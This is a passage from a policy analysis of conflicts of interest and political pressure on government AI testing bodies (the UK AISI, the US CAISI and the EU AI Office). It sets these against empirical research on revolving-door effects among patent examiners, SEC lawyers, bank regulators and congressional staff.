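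Testing also leaves a lot to the tester's judgement. Testers choose which dangers to look for and write tasks that would reveal them. They give the model tools and instructions and decide how long to keep improving these, because a model that fails with a crude set-up may succeed with a better one. Finally, they decide how serious the result is and how to describe it. A tester who wanted to go easy on a company could stop a week early, and the report would still accurately describe everything the testers had tried.

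Test results can be worth a lot of money. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American models and were easier to hijack. This gave DeepSeek's American competitors a selling point.

A favourable finding can also help a company. In June 2026, the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, barred Anthropic from offering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models, to users abroad, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The department lifted the controls about two weeks later. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Anthropic's statement from the time that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is the company's account of the researchers' view, and it doesn't establish that their view ended the controls. But Anthropic evidently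 expected government testers' approval to help its case.

### AISI's leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Three of AISI's senior leaders have worked at frontier labs. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, led teams at both OpenAI and DeepMind. Chris Summerfield, its research director, is an Oxford neuroscientist who also worked at DeepMind. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, where he was chief AI officer. They oversee more than 100 technical staff from company, university and nonprofit labs.

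Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so test results can quickly reach someone who can act on them. But this also means a former OpenAI manager both helps to run the tests and advises on policy towards the companies, so any lingering sympathy or grudge would matter more than a junior tester's.

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gives two reasons for taking a government job in April 2024. He thought that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that technical work close to policy was even more understaffed than safety work inside the labs. He also found lab work "uneasy to live in day to day", because safety research there can speed up AI as well as make it safer. He writes that most people at the labs mean well, but that the market constantly pushes them to put speed before caution.

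Someone who left for these reasons seems unlikely to be lenient with a former employer. The essay covers only one person and, as a recruitment piece, presents the move in a good light. Still, it makes the simplest worry, that former lab staff remain loyal to their labs, less plausible in this case.

The essay better fits a different worry, that people who leave the labs because they fear advanced AI will bring that view with them. They may also bring a preference for methods they helped to invent. Irving, for example, co-wrote a 2018 OpenAI paper that proposed making AI systems safer by having them debate each other in front of a human judge. AISI has since published research on how such debates could support an argument that a system is safe. AISI hired Irving for this kind of knowledge, and there is nothing improper about using it. But an institute whose senior scientists trained in a few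 labs could share those labs' blind spots, even if the scientists sold their shares.

### Ian Hogarth's declaration

AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, had stakes in several AI companies besides Anthropic when he took the post. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology last updated in February 2025, sets out his agreement with the department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant. The agreement has applied since his appointment in June 2023, when AISI was still a government taskforce.

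| Interest | What happened to it |
| --- | --- |
| Shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera | Within the institute's scope; sold |
| Shares in Stability AI | Within scope; kept, with arrangements so that Hogarth gains nothing personally |
| Shares in Faculty | Outside scope; sold anyway |
| Other shareholdings | Declared privately to the permanent secretary, who took no action because they were outside scope |
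| Partnership in Plural, an investment firm | Kept, with limits on his part in some decisions |
| Chair of Phasecraft; director of Unitary, Proxima Fusion, Oriole Networks, Hadash and Plural UK Management | Kept |
| Spouse's job as chief executive of Supercritical, a carbon removal start-up, and spouse's investments | Declared; the department judged the investments outside scope |

Conjecture and Lakera work on AI safety and security, Stability AI is known for its image generator, and Faculty is a British AI consultancy that has also worked for the institute.

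The agreement has three main requirements. Hogarth may not hold investments directly related to the institute's work. He must recuse himself from procurement decisions involving companies in which he has a financial interest. He also must not pass non-public information from his role to his outside interests.

He also continues his normal work at Plural but stays out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He has given up any direct economic interest in such companies, except where he is only a minority, passive investor in a collective fund.

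Hogarth received the price that the shares would have fetched in June 2023, when he became chair, rather than their price on the day of the sale. He therefore had no reason to delay a sale, and nothing the institute did after his appointment could make him richer through those shares. The declaration does not name the buyers, who would have gained from any rise in the shares' value between June 2023 and the sale.

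Hogarth's shares in Stability AI are harder to assess, because the department doesn't explain how he can keep them without benefiting from them. He might have promised the proceeds to charity, which would remove the personal gain, though he might still prefer the charity to do well.

The agreement is weakest in dealing with confidential information. A chair of AISI might learn months before the public that a new model can do the job a start-up sells as its main product, which would be a reason not to invest in that start-up. Hogarth cannot tell his partners, and he stays out of decisions about companies within the institute's scope. But the start-up might be a legal or accounting business outside that scope, and he would then have to decide whether to invest while ignoring something he knows. Several of the companies he still helps to direct also have some connection to AI. Oriole Networks,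 for example, develops optical networking for AI data centres, so it should benefit if the industry keeps growing.

These gaps are small, the arrangement is unusually thorough, and the chair does not run the tests. The department's list of Hogarth's appointments ends on 9 December 2025, but AISI still described him as chair in 2026.

### What binds ordinary staff

AISI is part of a government department, so its employees are civil servants covered by the Civil Service Management Code. The code lets civil servants own shares unless their work requires limits. They must not take part in a decision that could affect the value of their investments or use official information for private gain. They must also declare any business interests or shareholdings, including those of close family, that they could further through their position. The department can then tell them to sell or keep the holding,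 or how to manage it.

An AISI researcher with Anthropic shares would therefore have to declare them before testing an Anthropic model, and would normally have to sell them or do other work. The British rule resembles section 208 in America, but it is a condition of employment rather than a criminal law. It also gives the department more discretion to decide, case by case, what each person must do.

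The public cannot see most of those decisions. Departments publish some interests of their board members and senior officials, but not normally those of research engineers. An outsider can find out what the part-time chair did with a stake in Faculty, but usually not whether the person who tested a particular model still owned shares in its developer.

Former lab staff may also be unable to sell their shares for a while. Many Anthropic employees, for example, have to keep most of theirs until spring 2027. An engineer who leaves Anthropic for AISI this winter could have to wait several months, even if willing to sell everything. Until then, the institute would have to keep that engineer away from Anthropic's models and probably from its competitors' models too, since a bad result for OpenAI could help Anthropic.

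CAISI's staff are federal employees, so section 208 covers them. Federal ethics regulations add an impartiality rule that matters more for former lab staff who have sold their shares. For one year after leaving an employer, an official should generally not work on a contract, investigation or similar matter involving that employer if a reasonable person would question the official's impartiality. Testing a company's model under an agreement with that company would probably count as such a matter. The agency can authorise the work if the government's need for the official outweighs the concern.

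The one-year wait addresses the most obvious problem, officials judging the work of people who were recently their colleagues. It does little about friendships that last longer than a year, and it ends even if an official hopes to return to the lab.

### Secondees and the EU AI Office

The former lab employees who lead AISI left their companies to join government. A secondee would still have reason to please their company. If Google DeepMind lent AISI a researcher for a year and kept paying their salary, DeepMind would decide on the researcher's next promotion while they helped test DeepMind's or OpenAI's products. AISI would also find it difficult to give the researcher useful work on model testing without giving them confidential information about a competitor.

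British rules allow frontier labs, in principle, to lend staff to AISI. AISI's careers page mentions secondments, and the Civil Service Commission lets departments bring in secondees without an open competition, normally for up to two years. Neither source shows whether a lab has ever lent AISI an employee. The department would hold the agreement for any such secondment, so a minister could confirm whether there have been any by answering a parliamentary question that named the labs.

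Companies cannot lend staff to the US government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which would be the most obvious route. But NIST has long let guest researchers from industry work in its laboratories while their employers pay them. This makes sense when a company's engineer helps NIST measure the strength of a new alloy, but it would be harder to defend for someone with access to unreleased models.

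The European Union has a stricter rule for secondees. The European Commission's 2008 decision on seconded national experts reserves the scheme mainly for staff of national governments and international organisations, whose home employers keep paying them. The Commission can make exceptions only for staff of public bodies and of independent universities or research organisations that do not distribute profits, so employees of a company such as OpenAI or Google would not qualify. A conflict of interest could do more direct damage at the Commission's AI Office than at AISI, which cannot fine anyone. The AI Office supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and the Commission can fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

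Former lab employees can still take an ordinary job at the AI Office. The EU's staff rules require the Commission to check candidates for personal interests that could impair their independence, and employees must report any that arise later. The AI Act also creates a panel of scientific experts who can warn the office about dangerous models, and requires them to be independent of every AI developer. This requirement is clear, but it excludes many of the people who know the models best. AISI accepted a greater risk of conflicts of interest to hire such people.

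### Paul Christiano and the objections at NIST

In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Few people had more experience of the work the institute needed to do. Christiano had led research on language model alignment at OpenAI and helped invent the technique of training models with human feedback. He left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team examined early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release.

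His closest company tie in 2024 was to Anthropic rather than OpenAI. He was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that has no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. He stepped down when he joined the government, but a reasonable outsider might still have wanted him to stay away from tests of Anthropic's models for a time.

The reported objections from NIST staff concerned Christiano's links to effective altruism and to longtermism, the related view that people should give great weight to the distant future. In March 2024, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that some staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over his expected appointment. It cited at least two anonymous sources, who said the critics feared these links could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also complained that the department had rushed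 the appointment through without telling staff. With so few sources, the report cannot establish how many staff shared these concerns.

The critics' worry resembles the one about Horizon's fellows in Congress, that people with a particular view of AI risk would choose what the government focuses on. Christiano had publicly put the chance of an AI takeover at well over 10%. Someone with that belief might design more tests for loss of control and fewer for discrimination or fraud. But anyone who runs a testing programme has to decide which dangers come first, and a director who thought the risk of takeover was negligible would also be acting on a contested belief. NIST could not expect a head of AI safety to have no opinion on the subject, but it could reasonably ask Christiano to publish methods that others could check.

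The complaint about process is stronger. Raimondo, a political appointee, chose someone for a technical post in an agency that prides itself on neutral science, and VentureBeat's sources said the agency's scientists had little say.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, another AI lab researcher, as director of CAISI. At OpenAI, Burns had co-led a well-known study of whether weak models can supervise stronger ones. He had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

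Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. The company had told the Pentagon that it could not use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had responded by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the two sides were fighting in court.

Burns lasted four days in the job, and the Washington Post and the Commerce Department gave different accounts of why. *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (Slashdot, 2026) summarises the Post's account, which came from anonymous sources. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's account.

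| | The Post's sources | The Commerce Department |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had Burns started? | Yes, on Monday 20 April; he was asked to resign on Thursday | He was still in the onboarding process |
| Who made the decision? | The White House | The department |
| Why? | Officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic | It had decided to "move in a different direction" |

The disagreement over whether Burns had started may only be about wording, since people in their first week of a government job are usually still completing paperwork. A note at the end of Mitchell's article withdraws its original wording that Burns would leave CAISI, which suggests that someone cared about the distinction. The department would look less erratic if it had changed its mind about a candidate than if it had removed a director within a week.

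The Post's sources are more convincing about the reason, because the department gave none. They also said that some senior White House figures had not heard about the choice of Burns in advance, which would explain why the objection came so late. If the department had found an ethics problem it could not solve, it could have said so in general terms without embarrassing Burns. Instead, it thanked him for his willingness to serve and announced that Chris Fall, a scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, would take the job.

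#### Was it conflict management?

Burns had a real conflict of interest because he came almost directly from Anthropic, whose models CAISI tests. Under the impartiality rule, he would probably have had to stay out of those tests for a year unless the department authorised him to take part. This is a minor inconvenience for a junior researcher, but a director who cannot deal with one of the three or four most important companies cannot do a large part of the job. Deputies may also find it awkward to give the director bad news about former colleagues. An agency could sensibly prefer a candidate without this conflict.

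But an agency that was managing a conflict would have raised it before Burns accepted. His career was publicly known, and the usual remedies were available. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that Burns had already given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country to take the post. If so, he had removed his main financial interest, leaving a perceived conflict of the kind agencies ordinarily handle with recusal.

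The administration was also far less strict about company ties elsewhere. Only weeks earlier, the Justice Department had decided that Tech Force managers, who keep their company jobs, could receive company shares while working for the government. Their agencies can assign them to projects that don't involve their companies, which is harder to do for the head of CAISI. Even so, it is odd that the government could accept an employee on leave from OpenAI when it would not accept someone who had resigned from Anthropic.

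Nobody reportedly objected to Burns's years at OpenAI, but that proves little. He had left more than a year before, so the impartiality rule would no longer have covered his time there.

The White House was not simply shutting out everyone connected with Anthropic, which also complicates the political explanation. On 17 April, three days before Burns started, the White House chief of staff and the treasury secretary met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the meeting as a sign of a possible thaw. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that by 1 May the White House was "inching toward welcoming Anthropic back" because the company's best models were too powerful to ignore. Some officials may have been trying to repair the relationship when others discovered that a former Anthropic researcher was about to run the government's tests,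 and putting him in charge during those talks could have looked like a concession.

On the available evidence, the dispute with Anthropic is the most likely reason for the removal. Ball thought this was obvious and called it "a dumb but predictable own goal".

Burns's removal may still have avoided a later problem. When Anthropic cited CAISI's good opinion of its safeguards in June, CAISI's director was a career science manager with no known tie to the company. If Burns had been director, Anthropic's opponents would have dismissed the finding, even if he had recused himself and the researchers had run the same tests.

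Burns's political removal also gave future candidates a reason to hesitate. He appears to have done what ethics watchdogs ask for by resigning and giving up stock, yet he lost his government job within a week. A Tech Force manager in the same position could have returned to the company with unvested shares intact. People who cut their ties before joining the government take a bigger personal risk than people who keep them.

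### CAISI moves towards the White House

Fall resigned on 20 July 2026, after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a Commerce Department official as saying the appointment "was always intended to be temporary". That is hard to reconcile with the department's April announcement, which did not describe the appointment as interim. It called Fall the next director and praised "the scientific leadership needed to ensure America leads the world" in evaluating frontier models. No public explanation for his departure has appeared, and he had no reported company tie that could account for it.

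Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director of CAISI. He had been sworn in as head of NIST only three weeks earlier, according to NIST (2026), so CAISI was one of his many responsibilities. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the permanent post was still empty sixteen weeks later.

CAISI also suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and by August Congress was asking why, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News. Publication is one of the few protections against every kind of pressure on a tester. If a report is public, outside researchers can try to repeat the tests, and a company or politician who wants a softer conclusion has to persuade the testers to put their names to it. If nobody outside the government sees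 the report, a change in wording may go unnoticed.

In October, the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the three would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI.

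By then the government had also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the title of its NIST page, but kept it as the main point of contact for companies that want their models tested. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the new reporting line was informal. Officially, the centre remained part of the Commerce Department.

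The arrangement changed again later in November, when the president chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace Cairncross (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). Jay Clayton was to run the cyber office while Davies awaited Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). Clayton was already director of national intelligence and, since October, the president's AI czar. If the reporting line belongs to the office rather than to Cairncross personally, some of the government's AI testers now report to the head of its intelligence agencies.

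#### Company influence and political influence

Supporters of the move argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. They have a point, because CAISI's budget is about an eighth of AISI's, and test results are of little use if nobody with power reads them. AISI also benefits from political backing. It is part of a ministry, advertises its support from the prime minister's office and shares its chief technology officer with the prime minister. Neither institute is independent of politicians the way a court is.

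Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. If they are right, a company could complain to the White House about a damaging report, and the White House could ask the testers' new managers to soften it, even if the testers had sold all their shares and never worked for a lab. Testers moved to the White House would also still be among people with industry ties, since Kratsios was an executive at the training-data company Scale AI before he returned to government.

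Political control can also hurt a company. An administration in a dispute with Anthropic could press testers to call the company's safeguards weak, or delay a good result until another company had won a contract. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI finding to help or hurt a company. According to Anthropic's account of the June controls, the testers apparently reached a conclusion that helped a company their own department was restricting, which suggests why their independence is valuable.

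The two problems need different remedies. Divestment and recusal would have dealt with most of Burns's ties to Anthropic, but would not have saved his job. A fixed term for the director, with removal only for a stated cause, would make it harder for a White House to push someone out in four days, but would also protect a director who was too friendly with a lab. Representative Jay Obernolte wants Congress to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. That would make the centre harder to abolish. To protect its findings as well, the law would need to specify who can remove the director and require CAISI to publish its results, except for details that would help an attacker.

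## Evidence on whether outside ties change official decisions

Reporters, watchdogs and a senator have looked into privately funded placements in the US government and found no order from a funder to a fellow, and no decision that an outside tie clearly changed. This is only mildly reassuring, because a tie can affect policy without anyone giving an order, and a reporter looking at one office can rarely tell whether it would have acted differently with other staff. Economists and political scientists have had better data in other fields, where they could follow thousands of official decisions and the careers of the people who made them.

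### Influence without instructions

A funder or home employer could affect a placed person's work in at least five ways without telling them what to do.

| Channel | How it would work | What it predicts | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | A programme picks people who already agree with its funder | Fellows' views differ from those of equally qualified applicants it rejected | Fellows and rejected finalists hold the same range of views |
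| Shared assumptions | People who trained in the same places notice the same problems and trust the same methods | They make similar choices even where their funder or former employer gains nothing | Colleagues from other backgrounds make the same choices |
| Access and information | The placement gives an outside organisation useful knowledge or contacts | The organisation does better afterwards, even if every official decision was fair | It does no better than similar organisations that placed nobody |
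| Loyalty to a home employer | The person wants to please managers they will return to | They treat that employer more gently than its rivals | They treat all companies alike |
| Hope of a future job | The person wants to impress possible employers | Their behaviour changes towards those employers, most of all when the employers are hiring | Job prospects make no difference |

Selection and shared assumptions are hard to detect because the person sincerely holds the views in question. A fellow who has always favoured export controls on chips would write the same memo if the Senate paid the salary. Shared assumptions can also develop on the job. According to ProMarket, lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) deal constantly with the lawyers who defend companies and hardly ever with those who sue companies for investors. SEC lawyers may pick up the defence lawyers' hostility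 to private lawsuits even if no one offers them a job.

Outside information seems likely to carry a lot of weight in AI policy. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies, which are "not disinterested". The article does not measure this, and its argument applies as much to lobbyists as to placements.

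Hope of a future job could make an official more lenient or stricter. Under the capture hypothesis, which economists also call "rent seeking" or "quid pro quo", officials go easy on companies that might hire them. Under the expertise hypothesis, also called "human capital" or "regulatory schooling", employers want people who are good at the work, so ambitious officials have a reason to be tough and thorough. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether employers are paying for contacts or for skill.

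Zheng's *The revolving door* adds a third possibility, that officials favour rules that create a market for services they could later sell. A government AI tester who planned to open an auditing firm would have a reason to recommend compulsory audits. AI companies might dislike that recommendation, but a private interest would still have affected it.

### Officials and their future employers

The best evidence for capture comes from the US patent office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later jobs. Examiners who left for private practice mostly joined law firms that file applications for inventors. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked.

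Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate. The gap remained after accounting for each examiner's overall leniency and each firm's overall success rate.

Examiners might still have approved a firm's applications, and later joined it, because the firm did good work. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that had not hired the examiner but had offices in the same postal district as the firm that did, since the examiner could plausibly have hoped to work at any of them. Grant rates for these firms were also 6.2% to 11% higher. Leniency towards future employers was greatest in years when firms were hiring heavily. The patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that weaker applications were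 getting through.

Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce this pattern without a deal between an examiner and a firm. They also warn against concluding that the office should stop examiners from taking these jobs, since the prospect of private practice may attract able people and make them work harder.

A government AI tester resembles a patent examiner in some ways. Both make technical judgements about an identifiable applicant, and their supervisors can't easily check those judgements. Patent supervisors have to review every application, but Tabakovic and Wollmann call this mostly a "rubber stamp". The financial temptation is larger in AI. An examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, compared with a starting salary of up to $160,000 for a patent attorney. A frontier lab can offer several times a tester's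 government pay. But AI testers work in teams on a small number of important models, so a favour is harder to hide than it would be among a million patent files.

Tabakovic and Wollmann's finding of leniency towards law firms applies less well to congressional fellows, who seldom make decisions about a single company. Most Horizon alumni also go on to jobs in government or at think tanks. A fellow hoping for such a job might want to please foundations, but nobody has measured that in a comparable way.

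#### Where ambitious officials were tougher

At the SEC, the prospect of a private job was associated with stricter enforcement. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers measured strictness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

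SEC lawyers who left for firms that specialised in defending clients against the agency had been tougher enforcers than their colleagues. When the future employer was at the 75th percentile of specialisation rather than the median, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and the SEC was 7.4% more likely to charge the chief executive. This may be because the best lawyers won bigger cases and also received the best offers. The researchers tried to allow for this by controlling for each lawyer's law school and experience, and the result held.

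There were also some signs of favouritism. Among SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms, those who had worked at the Washington headquarters were associated with fewer criminal proceedings. Clients of defence firms with many former SEC lawyers also faced lower damages. Each pattern appeared in only one of the three measures.

The study's main gap is that it begins only after the SEC has filed charges, so it would miss a lawyer who dropped an investigation as a favour to a future employer. In The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight said his group had found contacts between current and former staff "long before an investigation got to the litigation stage". A similar study of AI testers would miss any tests they left out as a favour to a lab.

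The patent and SEC findings can be reconciled because the SEC researchers measured how tough lawyers were in general, while Tabakovic and Wollmann measured how examiners treated particular firms. None of the SEC lawyers joined a firm they had litigated against, so the study offers little evidence about favours to a specific employer. An AI tester could likewise have earned a reputation for rigour that makes every lab want to hire them, and still be slightly more lenient with the lab they hope to join.

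The jobs also differ in what being tough shows a future employer. An SEC lawyer who badly beats a defence law firm has shown that firm their skill, while a patent examiner who rejects a law firm's application has mostly shown that they are strict. AI testing seems closer to the SEC's work, because labs need people who can find dangerous flaws in models, and a tester who finds one has shown that skill.

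#### Bank regulators

Research on banking mostly favours the expertise hypothesis, but its tests are weaker. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of about 34,000 current and former bank regulators from their online CVs. More regulators left for the private sector in periods of strict enforcement, and more people joined the regulators. If regulators won private jobs by being lenient, fewer should have left in those periods. The three economists call this evidence "admittedly naïve", because overall flows don't show how one regulator treated one bank. Strict enforcement could also make banks want more compliance staff, whether or not some regulators had done them favours.

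The CVs also show that agencies have a hard time keeping experts. About 88% of people who started in bank regulation in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Better-educated regulators tended to leave sooner.

Shive and Forster's *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) examines firms that hired former regulators between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after a hire, firm-specific share price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level. Firms also borrowed less. These changes fit hiring for help with managing risk better than hiring to repay a favour. Shive and Forster found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before or after a hire. But they could see only public enforcement, so they conclude just that any trading of favours "is not flagrant".

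More recent research by Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that regulators who move between government and industry issue more enforcement actions than those who do not. By contrast, according to Lucca and colleagues, a 1986 study by Cohen found that members of the Federal Communications Commission who later worked in the industry voted more often in its favour during their last year in office. Cohen's study concerned officials who made policy rather than enforced it.

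Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on SEC staff inconclusive. That is a fair description of the research on financial regulation as a whole, because the studies that found no capture could not have detected its subtler forms. The patent result is harder to dismiss because it is based on individual decisions about individual firms.

### People who arrive from industry or expect to go back

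All these results concern officials leaving government. Much less research covers people who join government from industry, such as the former lab staff at AISI, or who expect to return to the company they came from, such as secondees and US Tech Force managers.

deHaan and colleagues did make one test of people arriving from the private sector. They had job histories for 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case, and in 141 of these the lawyer had come to the SEC from a law firm. These lawyers were neither softer nor tougher than the rest, even when their old firm regularly defended clients against the SEC.

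This is the closest measured parallel to a former OpenAI or DeepMind researcher at AISI, and it counts against the idea that people who once worked for the other side stay loyal to it. But the sample was so small that the study could have missed a modest effect, and the lawyers had worked for the accused companies' advisers, not for the companies themselves. The finding is therefore most relevant to a former lab employee who has sold their shares. It provides little reassurance about a Tech Force manager who keeps a job and unvested shares at the company.

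The European Commission provides a better test of loyalty to a home employer because it borrows officials from national governments that keep paying them. Trondal, Murdoch and Geys (*On Trojan Horses and Revolving Doors*, 2015) surveyed about 400 of these secondees and judged them likely to be fairly independent of their home governments. Their summary for the London School of Economics, *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence* (2015), reports only weak support for the theory that secondees who expect to return to their home employer are less independent. A blurred line between the secondee's two organisations seemed to matter more.

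Murdoch, Trondal and Geys also found some evidence that secondees bring views from home with them. In *Representative bureaucracy*, they report that secondees from countries that wanted to keep more power at national level were more likely to see themselves as representatives of their home government. Shared assumptions could explain this as easily as career pressure.

Both results rely on secondees' own accounts, and people may not notice or admit divided loyalties. The surveys make it less likely that every secondee acts as an agent of their home employer. But national governments don't pay their officials in stock, so the surveys can't show how an AI lab researcher would behave with a large sum at stake.

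#### What home employers learn

The most directly applicable research concerns the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research. The NSF borrows academics, called rotators, from their universities to help run its grant programmes, often under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. *The value of insiders as mentors* (Hoenen and Kolympiris, 2020) found that within two years of a rotator's return, new assistant professors in the rotator's department were more likely to win small and medium-sized grants than similar academics in three comparison groups. An earlier version, *The value of insiders* (Kolympiris and Hoenen, 2018), estimated the gain at almost $200,000 in NSF funding for each new assistant professor, which doubled their research resources.

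The evidence suggests that rotators mentored junior colleagues and so passed on what they had learned. The university could benefit in this way without any rotator favouring it while working for the government. NSF openly promotes this benefit on its *Rotator Program* page, where it invites academics to bring "strategic expertise back to your home institution".

Among universities this may do little harm, and it could improve the quality of applications. It would be more troubling if a secondee returned to an AI lab knowing how a testing institute checks models for dangerous abilities. The lab could use that knowledge to make its models safer or to prepare them for the tests. In either case, someone who examined only the secondee's official decisions would find nothing wrong and miss what the lab had gained.

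### Congressional staff

Congressional fellows have influence only if members of Congress act on what their staff tell them, and there is some evidence that they do. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) cites Montgomery and Nyhan's finding that members who had exchanged senior staff behaved more alike than their other characteristics would predict.

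In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed 101 chiefs of staff, legislative directors and other senior aides about what their constituents wanted on five prominent issues, including gun control and the minimum wage. They then compared the aides' estimates with data on constituents' actual opinions. Aides who had more contact with business and conservative groups than with other groups made larger errors, and so did aides whose own opinions differed from their constituents'.

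The survey also included a list experiment, a method for asking embarrassing questions. Respondents report how many statements on a list apply to them, without saying which. A randomly chosen group sees one extra statement, and the difference between the groups' average counts gives the share of people the extra statement applies to. By this method, about 45% of the aides had changed their opinion about legislation after a group gave their member a campaign contribution.

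That estimate is rough, because only 101 people took part, a response rate of 9.6%. The survey also measured perceptions and opinions, and did not follow any bill. Still, it makes two of the worries about fellows more plausible. An aide's personal views affected how they saw the public, so it matters whom a programme selects. And if a contribution to the member can change an aide's mind, a free expert for the office might create some goodwill towards whoever pays for them.

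The aides in the survey who misjudged their constituents were senior employees, not visiting fellows, which also weakens the contrast between fellows and ordinary staff. An office that turns down a privately funded AI fellow may rely on a lobbyist instead, so accepting even a fellow with strong opinions could make the office better informed.

### Research on influence over AI policy

Research on AI policy has so far described how companies try to influence it but has not measured how far they succeed. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and experts at think tanks and other nonprofits. They counted a policy as captured only if it went against the public interest because of industry influence. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured, though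 many worried about how much influence the industry had.

In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence, in which companies help decide which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Thirteen named advocacy, ten named influence over academic research, and seven named the status that policymakers give to technical experts and executives. The experts disagreed about people moving between government and industry. Some saw no major problem yet, while others expected one once AI rules were in force, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them.

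A few comments dealt with placements directly. One academic said that some government roles have no public funding or need a third party to pay for them, and that companies can provide the money. A former congressional staffer thought that extra technical expertise sometimes made offices less likely to choose "the most extreme" forms of regulation. It is hard to know whether that is a good thing, because the experts may have spotted rules that would not work or may have brought the industry's assumptions with them.

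The staffer's comment also conflicts with the complaint about Horizon's fellows, whom critics suspected of promoting strict licences for AI developers. Most interviewees likewise feared that industry influence would make regulation too weak, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors.

Seventeen interviews can identify channels of influence worth studying but can't measure their effects. An expert may mention agenda-setting because it works or because it is easy to see. The researchers did not interview anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The lead author also had a professional connection to the field being studied, as a policy fellow at RAND, the think tank whose AI work Open Philanthropy had funded.

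In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways in which companies capture regulation, such as lobbying and retaliation against whistleblowers, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Ten involved people moving between government and industry: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, an official kept a stake in a company while in office.

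These counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Movement between government and industry appeared in 24% of the articles they collected themselves, but in only 5% of those they sampled from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. The categories also left a lot to interpretation. Two people read each article, and at first they chose the same set of labels for 21 of the 100 and had no label in common for 35. They settled most disagreements by discussion and dropped labels on which they could not agree. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list is most useful for showing that placements are one of many channels of influence, and that a company shut out of one could turn to another.

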